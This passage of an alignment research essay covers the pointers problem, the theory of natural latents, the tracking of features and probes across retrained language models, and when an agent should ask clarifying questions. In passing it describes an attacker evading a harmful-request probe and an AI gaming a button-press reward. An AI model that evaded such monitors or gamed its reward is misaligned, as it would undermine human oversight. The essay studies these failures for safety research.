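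Many discoveries may not require a translation. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, such as those with tables and chairs. People can therefore keep their values when their beliefs about atoms and quarks change radically. A gardener who learns about plant cells still wants the same hedge. In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens to values if the high-level model itself changes radically, for example if a robot's new model no longer groups plants into hedges.

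## Values that point at hidden variables, and when two models share them

When an AI works for a person, two models are involved from the start. The person's values refer to things in the person's model, and the AI has to find those things in its own. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that finding them is the main conceptual obstacle to building AI that does what people want.

### Caring about what nobody observes

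Someone who wants a friend to be happy never observes the happiness directly, but infers it from signs such as a smile or a cheerful voice. A latent variable is a variable in an agent's model that the agent infers instead of observing. Trees and cars are latent variables too, since the eye receives only light. Wentworth therefore treats a person as an agent whose utility function, U, takes latent variables of the agent's own model as its inputs. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected U.

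Such an agent may never find out how well it did. In one of Wentworth's examples, people pay to have their names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque before launch, the customers will never know, but they won't have got what they wanted. People also value the happiness of strangers they will never affect. They can make decisions without estimating that happiness, because they only need to compare the parts of U that their actions change. For the same reason, nobody can tell from their behaviour how much they value it.

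An AI could try to maximise the person's estimate of U. Suppose it shows the person pictures of several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some worlds contain a genocide that appears only in a few news photographs. The person ranks a world low if they notice such a photograph, and otherwise misses the genocide. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

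So the AI should maximise U itself, but U is defined only inside the person's model. If one of its inputs is the happiness of ghosts, nothing in the world determines that input. If the AI plans with the person's model, it will inherit that model's mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables that U takes as inputs. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

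### Objections from the discussion

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) notes that readers mistook several related problems for the main one. Kosoy, who proposed the rewards based on instrumental states, called the question important but not very new in a review. Kosoy thinks it closely resembles de Blanc's problem, except that the translation is from a user to an AI instead of from an agent's old model to its new one.

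Kosoy mainly criticizes Wentworth for giving the person a fixed model, although people learn. A learner considers many hypotheses, so its values must already apply to all of them. Kosoy suggests starting with a loose outline of the world and a reward r for each state of the outline. Each detailed hypothesis must then include a map ι from its states to the outline's states, and the value of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). For the gardening robot, the outline might contain one hedge with a height. A hypothesis with eleven bushes would need a rule for calculating the hedge's height from the bushes.

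A robot built this way never has an ontological crisis, because it considers only hypotheses that include such a rule. But the outline can't change, and the truth may fall outside it. AIXI-atomic had the same limitation in a much stricter form. A looser outline makes it less likely that the truth falls outside, but doesn't rule it out.

Another objection is that AI systems trained on human language already know what "happiness" refers to, so a person can ask for it. In the comments on *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, one reader argues that a language model learns its model of the world to work out what people mean, and so understands even "unicorn" and "vampire". This is convincing for everyday requests, but an AI can understand a request and pursue something else, as the diamond example showed. If training rewards an AI whenever its owner presses a button, the AI may supply a machine whose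 flaws the owner will notice only after pressing the button.

Understanding the word also doesn't settle what to do when its referent is missing, as with the ancestral spirits. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A helpful answer would probably address whether animals can suffer, but that isn't quite the same question, and other translations are possible. The commenters disagreed about whether people today are in a better position. One argued that scientific revolutions have become rarer, which suggests that our concepts now fit the world fairly well. Another replied that good predictions don't show that the underlying concepts are right, and that physicists were very satisfied with their theories just before 1900.

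Wentworth doesn't expect every latent variable to have a referent, but some surely do. An alien with a completely different model would still notice that Earth has many trees and that examining one helps to predict the others.

### Two conditions on a shared variable

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this remark about trees. In Wentworth's summary, most human concepts condense whatever information about one part of the world is relevant "far away", and a wide range of minds arrive at approximately the same concepts. Lewis also held that some referents are more natural than others, but this hypothesis explains naturalness in terms of what helps prediction, so researchers can test it.

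Some everyday evidence supports this. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible referents before they hear it. Wentworth also wanted a guarantee, and worked with David Lorell on a mathematical condition under which two models must share a variable. They published a first version in *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) and a simpler one in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025).

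Suppose a model describes two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas is an example. A thermometer reads the same in any two well-separated regions of a container, and once the temperature is known, the movements of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

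The 2025 paper requires each part alone to be enough to recover Λ. For more than two parts, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that Λ can be recovered from the remaining parts, whichever part is left out. With two parts, the two requirements are the same.

### A coin tossed two thousand times

Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of three kinds of coin, which land heads 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Someone takes a coin without knowing its kind and tosses it in two batches of 1,000. X₁ is the record of the first batch, X₂ is the record of the second, and Λ is the kind of coin.

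While the kind is unknown, each batch helps predict the other. If the first has about 700 heads, the second probably will too. Once the kind is known, the first batch no longer helps predict the second, so mediation holds exactly.

Redundancy very nearly holds. A fair coin gives 500 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. An observer would mistake it for another kind only if the count were at least 100 away from 500, which is more than six standard deviations and has a probability of less than one in a billion. The other two kinds are about as easy to recognise.

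Other variables satisfy only one of the conditions:

| Variable | Are the batches independent once it is known? | Does each batch reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of coin | Yes | Almost always |
| Whether it is a 70% coin | No, because a "no" leaves two kinds | Almost always |
| The full record of the first batch | Yes | No, because the second batch doesn't reveal it |

The conditions are harder to meet if the coin can have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. No finite number of tosses determines the exact bias, so Λ has to be a rounded value. We can measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair toss. Two batches of 1,000 tosses share about 3.9 bits of information. If Λ is the bias rounded to the nearest tenth, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about Λ, mostly for coins near a rounding boundary, and Λ accounts for all but about 0.9 of the shared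 bits. Finer rounding would account for more of the shared bits, but one batch would leave more uncertainty about Λ.

The parts also have to be large enough. If each toss were a separate part, redundancy would fail, since one toss reveals very little about the coin. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound also gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping observations into a few large parts.

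### When one variable determines another

The central theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′, even if the two variables come from different models. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) compares Λ to a pipe that is the only connection between X₁ and X₂, so any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

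The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

For the approximate case, let H(Y | Z) be the average number of bits needed to specify Y for someone who knows Z, and let I(Y; Z | Λ) be the number of bits that Y and Z still share once Λ is known. The mediation error, ε_med, is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The redundancy error, ε_red, is the larger of H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). The theorem then states that

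H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The proof uses redundancy once for each part.

1. X₁ leaves at most ε_red bits of doubt about Λ′, so H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + ε_red.
2. X₂ also leaves at most ε_red bits of doubt about Λ′. Anything that Λ′ reveals about X₁ is therefore available from X₂, except for at most ε_red bits, so I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

Adding the two gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell try this on the coin that can have any bias. Λ is the exact bias, which satisfies mediation perfectly. Λ′ is the side that came up more often in the first 1,000 tosses. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, almost all from coins that are close to fair. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about Λ′ given the bias to at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this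 bound to 0.058 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

### What this guarantees for two agents

Now suppose that Alice and Bob have different models, and Alice wants to be sure that her variable can be translated into Bob's terms. The guarantee needs three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- They divide what they observe into the same two parts.
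- Each one's latent variables satisfy mediation, which means that they fully explain why the parts are related.

If Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy, the theorem shows that it is a function of Bob's variables, whatever those are. Alice can check redundancy in her own model, so she can draw this conclusion about Bob's model without looking inside it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) presents this as the main attraction.

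Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's variable must satisfy redundancy, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone.

The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. The theorem also doesn't apply to the location of the robot whose corridor had two identical ends. The robot's observations don't reveal which end it is at, so its location fails the redundancy condition.

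### Almost agreeing on the predictions

The bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities. A version for agents who almost agree would be useful, since a person and an AI will never make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell published a counterexample to the obvious version in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

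A cable carries a message of a million random bits. X₁ is what goes in and X₂ is what comes out. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, so that X₂ equals X₁, but she assigns a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the cable being broken and putting out random bits. Bob's probabilities are reversed.

Alice's and Bob's models are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. That is as much evidence as 50 heads in a row, which is little for a system of two million bits. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, because it can be read from either end of the cable, while Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends are unrelated. Both variables satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

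One commenter asked whether this is a defect. A short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes lead someone to replace a concept. This seems right, but it means a person and an AI can't infer from a small divergence that they share concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest several repairs, such as using a different measure of closeness or judging both agents' variables against one true distribution. They also describe building the latent variable by drawing a new random value for each part given the others. In the cable example, Alice's and Bob's variables built this way still contain very different amounts of information, but what a given value implies about the message differs by only about 100 bits. Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound for this construction, but they call the bound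 mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

### A proof withdrawn and replaced

Exact natural latents are rare. Redundancy requires that f₁(X₁) always equal f₂(X₂). If noise makes every combination of X₁ and X₂ possible, however unlikely, this holds only when both functions are constant and so carry no information. Nearly all useful natural latents are therefore approximate, and it matters which kind of approximation a variable satisfies.

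A "stochastic" natural latent meets a weaker condition than redundancy. Once either part is known, the other adds nothing about the variable, but some doubt may remain. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up above a threshold temperature and a person has goose pimples below it. Someone who sees the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. Whether the temperature is above the threshold would be a "deterministic" latent, the stricter kind. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but the 2025 translation theorem is about deterministic ones, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that a stochastic latent always comes with a deterministic version.

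They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through it for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The translation theorem didn't depend on the flawed step. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with the help of language models and checked by the proof checker Lean. It shows that, for two observed parts, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one.

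Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees that a deterministic latent exists with an error below 0.1 bits, compared with 1.8 bits for a factor of 1,771.

### Whether people value natural latents

None of these theorems shows that the things people value are natural latents. A friend's mood may be one if both their face and their voice reveal it. But *The Pointers Problem* starts from cases in which appearances don't reveal what is true, such as a smile that is really a grimace. If the friend hides their mood well, neither face nor voice reveals it, so it fails the redundancy condition. The engraved plaque also fails this condition, at least over anything the customers will ever see.

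Alice could choose different parts, such as the activity of two regions of the friend's brain, since the theorem applies to any X₁ and X₂ on which both models agree. But she and the AI would first need to agree about those regions, and most people who care about a friend know nothing about them.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes searching an AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal and then directing the AI's planning towards it. In the comments, one reader objects that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural only for minds built like ours. "Chair" could be a milder case, since stools, rocking chairs and aircraft seats share little except that a human body can sit on them. An AI that predicts people's behaviour would have reason to learn such concepts, but it might represent them as facts about people rather than features of the world. Another commenter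 says natural latents give a better understanding of "extremely toy cases", and compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy.

Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold, and lists much that they leave open. They specify what information a concept must carry, but not how a mind will represent it or which laws connect one concept to another. Each natural latent is also defined over particular parts of the world. The redness of a marker may be a natural latent over pieces of the marker, and the redness of a car over pieces of the car, but this doesn't explain why both are red, the question that motivates *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024).

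The assumption of shared parts is also strong. De Blanc's method required both models to have the same sensor readings, which excluded the robot that got a better camera, and the translation theorem requires something similar. Suppose the owner looks at the hedge in daylight, while the robot has an infrared camera and a thermometer. The robot reads the temperature directly, but the owner has to infer it from frost on the leaves. One agent's observation is then the other's latent variable, and there may be no obvious X₁ and X₂ for them to agree on. Someone could line up the two sets of observations using a detailed model of the garden that includes both the owner's eyes and the robot's sensors, but people don't seem to need such a model to talk to each other. A blind gardener who knows a hedge by touch can discuss it with a sighted one, and the theorem doesn't explain how.

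## Finding the same feature in a retrained neural network

Wentworth proposes searching an AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal. A practical difficulty is that the AI will probably go through more training, and its developers will then have to find the same concept again. Researchers have tested how well they can do this in language models, mostly with simple concepts such as "percent sign" or "harmful request".

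A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, such as whether a sentence is in French.

### Why a unit's number is a bad name

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x and has two hidden units, which are units between the input and the output:

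h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), output = 3h₁ − 2h₂.

For x = 2, the hidden units have values 2 and 1, and the output is 4. Another network has the same units in the opposite order, with h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x) and output = −2h₁ + 3h₂. The two networks give the same output for every x, but "unit 1" computes max(0, x) in the first and max(0, x − 1) in the second.

The same is true of any network with one hidden layer. It computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁), where the matrices W₁ and W₂ contain the weights, b₁ is a list of offsets, and σ applies the same function to each unit separately. Let P be a matrix that puts the units in a new order, and Pᵀ the matrix that restores the old one. Then

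W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁).

The first step holds because σ is applied identically to every unit, so applying P before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and only the random start of training determines which one a network ends up with. This is the "edge 7" problem again. It is less serious than the symmetry of the tunnel's two mouths, because the two units in the example have different weights, so we can tell them apart by describing their weights.

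In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) aligned two networks that had the same design but different random starts. One of their methods runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs their units so that the activations are as similar as possible. Fast algorithms can find the best pairing exactly. Another method compares weights, which is harder because a unit's weights connect it to units in neighbouring layers, whose pairing is also unknown. It pairs the units in one layer while holding the pairings in the other layers fixed, and repeats this for each layer until no pairing changes.

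One can test a pairing by averaging the weights of the two aligned networks. Without alignment, the average usually performs badly. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two image-recognition networks trained on a standard set of small pictures, and could then mix their weights in any proportion without a loss in performance. They also constructed a case in which no pairing works. A pairing also matches every unit to one in the other network, even if that network has no similar unit.

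### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A single unit is often a poor referent because it may respond in many unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore usually look for a feature as a direction that can involve many units in a layer's activation space.

A linear probe is a pointer that stores such a direction, learned from labelled examples. To detect harmful requests, a researcher records a layer's activations x for a few hundred prompts, then fits weights w, which give the direction, and an offset b so that w·x + b tends to be positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones.

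A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained without labels, that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction, and the reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one feature. To interpret an entry, they read the texts that make it large and describe what those texts have in common.

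### One network, described twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each learned 32,768 features. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the encoding and decoding directions both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). By this test, the autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

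The language model hadn't changed, so whatever the missing features had responded to was still there. A pointer to one of them would have become a lost reference only because someone reran the tool that identified it. The pairing could also have produced a spurious reference. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but it was paired with a feature that responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Their similarity was only 0.10.

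Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated this kind of test with 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. The result isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models and numbers of features differed, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoding directions. More training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens (words or parts of words).

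Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Suppose a network represents a position in a garden using a plane of directions. One autoencoder might describe the plane with axes for north and east, and another with axes for northeast and southeast. Both describe the plane completely, though they share no axis. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 80 independent features and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. Unstable features in real models may not all arise this way, but the result suggests that a pointer to a whole region could survive where a pointer to one direction would not.

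Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Many of the unstable features respond to rare fragments of spelling. But the test measured average damage on ordinary text, and a feature that seldom matters there could still be the one a goal refers to.

A larger autoencoder can also split one feature into several more specific ones, as happened in earlier work that Paulo and Belrose cite. A feature for words starting with L can stop responding to "lion" because a separate feature now covers that word. The L feature's old description still looks right, so a user might not notice that it misses "lion". A similar error occurs in CAD programs when a face splits and one piece keeps the name of the whole.

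### Following features with a crosscoder

Training a new autoencoder for each version of a network means having to match features between autoencoders. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features for several versions. It has separate encoding and decoding directions for each version, and a penalty during training shrinks a feature's decoding direction towards zero in any version where the feature isn't needed.

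In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to compare checkpoints (saved versions) of language models from their original training. One of these models, Pythia 1B, learned early to choose verbs that agree with their subjects. Its accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would affect this task at three checkpoints, then expressed the effects as shares of their total.

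| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words containing "ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, more general grammatical features tended to replace features for particular word fragments. A share near zero doesn't prove that a feature is absent, since the model may represent the feature without using it for this task. The feature for "woman" probably didn't disappear and come back.

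In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found features for single languages at an early checkpoint and more features shared between languages later. They describe this as a merger, but that is an interpretation based on what people saw each feature respond to, because the crosscoder doesn't link an English feature to the multilingual one that replaces it. By contrast, FreeCAD's history map records which new face each old face became.

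Like Kripac's method for CAD, a crosscoder needs both the old model and the new one. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a model this size takes about 12 hours on one processor. Its weights start out random, so some of its features may also depend on the seed.

### Reusing a probe on the next version

The simplest option is to keep the old probe and hope that its direction still works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a chat model, and the other was a "distilled" model, which developers had trained further on reasoning texts written by a stronger model.

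Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The average direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC, which was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by at most 0.03. A probe responds only to movement along w, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that didn't affect it.

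The AUC only shows whether the ranking survives. When applied to the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in another set of prompts. When applied to the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. An owner who kept the old threshold would get more false alarms without any sign that the probe had changed. The probes were also partly wrong from the start, because they responded to the appearance of harm as well as to harm itself.

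Other kinds of training do more damage to probes. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to change their beliefs and behaviour. They then used truth probes fitted to the original models to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, but on the larger Llama 3.3 70B it fell only to 0.82. When they instead trained Qwen's earlier base version and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model, the AUC was 0.75.

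The probe may not have lost its referent on Qwen. After the training, the probability the model assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, so a probe that correctly tracked the model's beliefs would also have become worse at separating fact from fiction. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe.

A probe can even transfer between unrelated models. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 neutral sentences through pairs of models, found the rotation that best aligned their activations, and applied it to the probes. For properties of the prompt, such as whether it was harmful, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance accuracy of probes fitted directly to the new model. More flexible mappings aligned the neutral sentences better but transferred the probes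 less well, because they distorted the directions that the probes used. A good overall alignment between two models therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will transfer well.

### Which kinds of training leave a record

| Change | What carries over | How to look for an old feature |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the same network | The units, their order and their approximate weights | Reuse the old direction and test it on labelled examples |
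| A separately stored change to the weights | The original network, exactly | Compare the network with and without the change |
| Training again from a new random start | The design and perhaps the data | Run both networks on the same inputs and match their activations |
| A new design | Perhaps some of the data | Fit a mapping between the two activation spaces |

Further training can change a model a little or a lot. Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, had hardly changed. Their activations for each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, suggest tracking how existing features change during further training, because looking only for new ones may miss much of what happens.

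A complete set of checkpoints shows how each weight changed but, unlike the lineage record in CAD, not which old feature became which new one. This is because training only adjusts weights to reduce errors, without any specification of what the features are.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Matching features would be easier if all capable networks ended up with similar representations. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts that as networks grow, their representations will converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

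*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact. Larger networks have more dimensions and more layers to compare, and both raise similarity scores by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled 1,024 pairs of images and captions and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The correction lowered the correlation between language models' ability and a common measure of their overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each item's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

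In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that the agreement isn't only local. They linked all the items in each model into a tree with the smallest possible total length, and found that the trees of more capable models increasingly linked the same pairs of items. The trend weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. So the models' representations match more closely in which items belong together than in how far apart they are. A match in grouping may be enough to find a concept again, but a utility function usually also needs to measure how much of something there is.

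Other evidence counts against convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from their shared design. The remaining agreement was mostly in how the models process input, and they differed more in later processing. Current models also learn from much the same human-made text and pictures, so their agreement may be weak evidence about an AI with very different data.

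On balance, the evidence supports matching features by examples when two networks have similar training data and the concept is a property of the input, but it doesn't support assuming that every concept has a match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure isn't enough to show what a representation is about. The same difficulty arises in Putnam's permutation argument.

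### Features that carry values

Most of these experiments concern what a network recognises rather than its goals. Tsatsos's probes, for example, predict whether a model should refuse a request, but the study didn't measure whether the models refused.

Alpman and Altun tested one property of a model's own behaviour, whether it changes its answer to match the user's opinion. Transfer was worse for this property, with the AUC of one type of probe falling from 0.82 to 0.62 and that of another from 0.78 to 0.71. This was partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts. A better translation of the probe can't remove that disagreement, because the probe was fitted to a fact that differs between the models.

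A pointer would also be more likely to fail as part of a goal than in monitoring, because an agent that tries to maximise a feature's score would be searching for the feature's errors. Alpman and Altun tested a similar search by letting an attacker make 20 attempts to find wording that evaded a transferred probe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught only half of the attacks, compared with 83% for a probe fitted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, they also tried writing transferred directions back into a model to influence its processing, but this failed the criteria they had set in advance.

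The values may also change. Nutter and colleagues asked their models to choose between pairs of items from a fixed set of 500 and measured the strength of their preferences, from 0 for indifference to 100 for complete consistency. Training Qwen3-14B directly on the invented documents reduced the average from 65 to 33. A perfect method for tracking features could still find the features behind those preferences, but the preferences would determine fewer of the model's choices.

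## When an agent should ask which referent was meant

When it becomes unclear which of two things a goal refers to, an agent can act on the more likely reading, choose a plan that is acceptable under both, or ask the person who set the goal. Arbital recommended that the diamond maximiser ask.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an owner tells a gardening robot to dig out the old hedge, and the robot's new model contains two rows of bushes that fit the description. The robot assigns a probability of 0.9 that the owner meant the row by the wall (reading A) and 0.1 that the owner meant the row by the pond (reading B). Digging out the right row is worth 10. Digging out the wrong one is worth −100, because a mature hedge takes decades to replace. The robot could also clear the ground around both rows and leave the digging for later, which is worth 5 under either reading. Asking the owner which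 row to dig out subtracts 1, because it takes the owner's time.

| Plan | If A is right | If B is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig out the row by the wall | 10 | −100 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 |
| Dig out the row by the pond | −100 | 10 | −0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = −89 |
| Only clear the ground | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then dig | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A robot that maximised its average score and couldn't ask would sensibly clear the ground, but it would be more reckless if reading B were less likely. If B has probability p, digging by the wall is worth 10 − 110p, which is more than the 5 from clearing the ground when p is below about 4.5%. At 4%, the robot would dig there and accept a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the wrong hedge. Asking is still worth 9, so it beats digging by the wall unless p is below about 0.9%.

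In general, a perfectly reliable answer is worth

Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ U(a, r) − maxₐ Σᵣ P(r) U(a, r),

where r is a reading, a is a plan and U(a, r) is the plan's value under that reading. The first part lets the agent choose its plan after learning r, and the second makes it choose beforehand. In the example this is 10 − 5 = 5, so the question is worth its cost.

If one plan is best under every reading, the expected value is the same whether or not the agent asks, so the answer is worth nothing. For example, if the owner wants the old hedge watered and one sprinkler covers both rows, the robot should turn it on without asking. An agent that asked about every ambiguity would waste a lot of time on questions like this.

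Owners also make mistakes when they answer. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a rule for when an agent that can accept, reject or ask should ask. If the agent always follows the answer it gets, its best policy is to ask when its expected error from deciding alone is greater than the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answers.

Suppose the robot's owner names the wrong row 5% of the time. If the robot always obeys, asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 3.5, which is less than clearing the ground. But if the owner unexpectedly names the row by the pond, there is about a one in three chance that this is a slip. The robot could clear the ground in that case and dig only if the owner names the row by the wall, which makes asking worth 7.75. *CAPTURE* similarly notes that asking can be worthwhile in more cases than its rule covers.

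All of this depends on the probabilities. A robot that gave reading B only 0.5% would value digging at 9.45 and wouldn't ask.

### Noticing that there is something to ask

An agent can detect an ambiguity by keeping every reading that fits the examples it has seen, and checking whether a new case fits some of those readings but not others. If it does, the agent asks which was meant. Suppose the owner has shown the robot pictures of hedges, and all of them happen to be rows of box beside a wall. The readings that fit include "a row of box", "a row of any evergreen shrub" and "any row of plants beside a wall". Another row of box beside a wall fits all three, so the robot can trim it without asking. A row of yew beside a wall fits only the second and third, so the robot asks.

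Each answer eliminates at least one reading, so an agent with n readings needs at most n − 1 answers. If it can choose questions that split the list in half, ten questions are enough for about 1,000 readings. It never acts on a wrong reading as long as the right one was on the list and the answers are correct. Computer scientists study this kind of method as "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or say that it doesn't know, which it may do only a limited number of times.

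In practice nobody can list all the readings, and most of the differences between them don't matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the general problem inductive ambiguity identification, which means finding the respects in which labelled examples give little information about what people want. An agent learning what counts as a person might ask about the weather and altitude before it asks whether a body needs a brain, and by then its programmers may have stopped paying attention. The value-of-an-answer calculation helps because it puts questions that could change the plan first. But to use it, the agent must estimate how much each difference would matter to people, which is part of what it is trying to learn.

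An agent can also ask about the wrong concept. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, another Arbital page, retells an old story about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks. All the pictures with tanks came from sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise sunshine. A person might have asked, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" A system that only tried to find the exact boundary of its first idea would instead show the user meaningless patterns of medium brightness. The user would label them all "not tanks", and the system would conclude that tanks need very bright light.

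Armstrong's approach, concept extrapolation, uses unlabelled data to find the rival ideas. Suppose every labelled picture shows either a smiling face captioned "happy" or a frowning face captioned "sad". If some unlabelled pictures show a smile with the caption "sad", the system can train two classifiers that agree on the labelled pictures and disagree on these. It then shows the person one such picture and asks which label is right. This works only if the agent has, or can generate, data on which the two ideas give different labels.

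### Guarantees when mistakes are permanent

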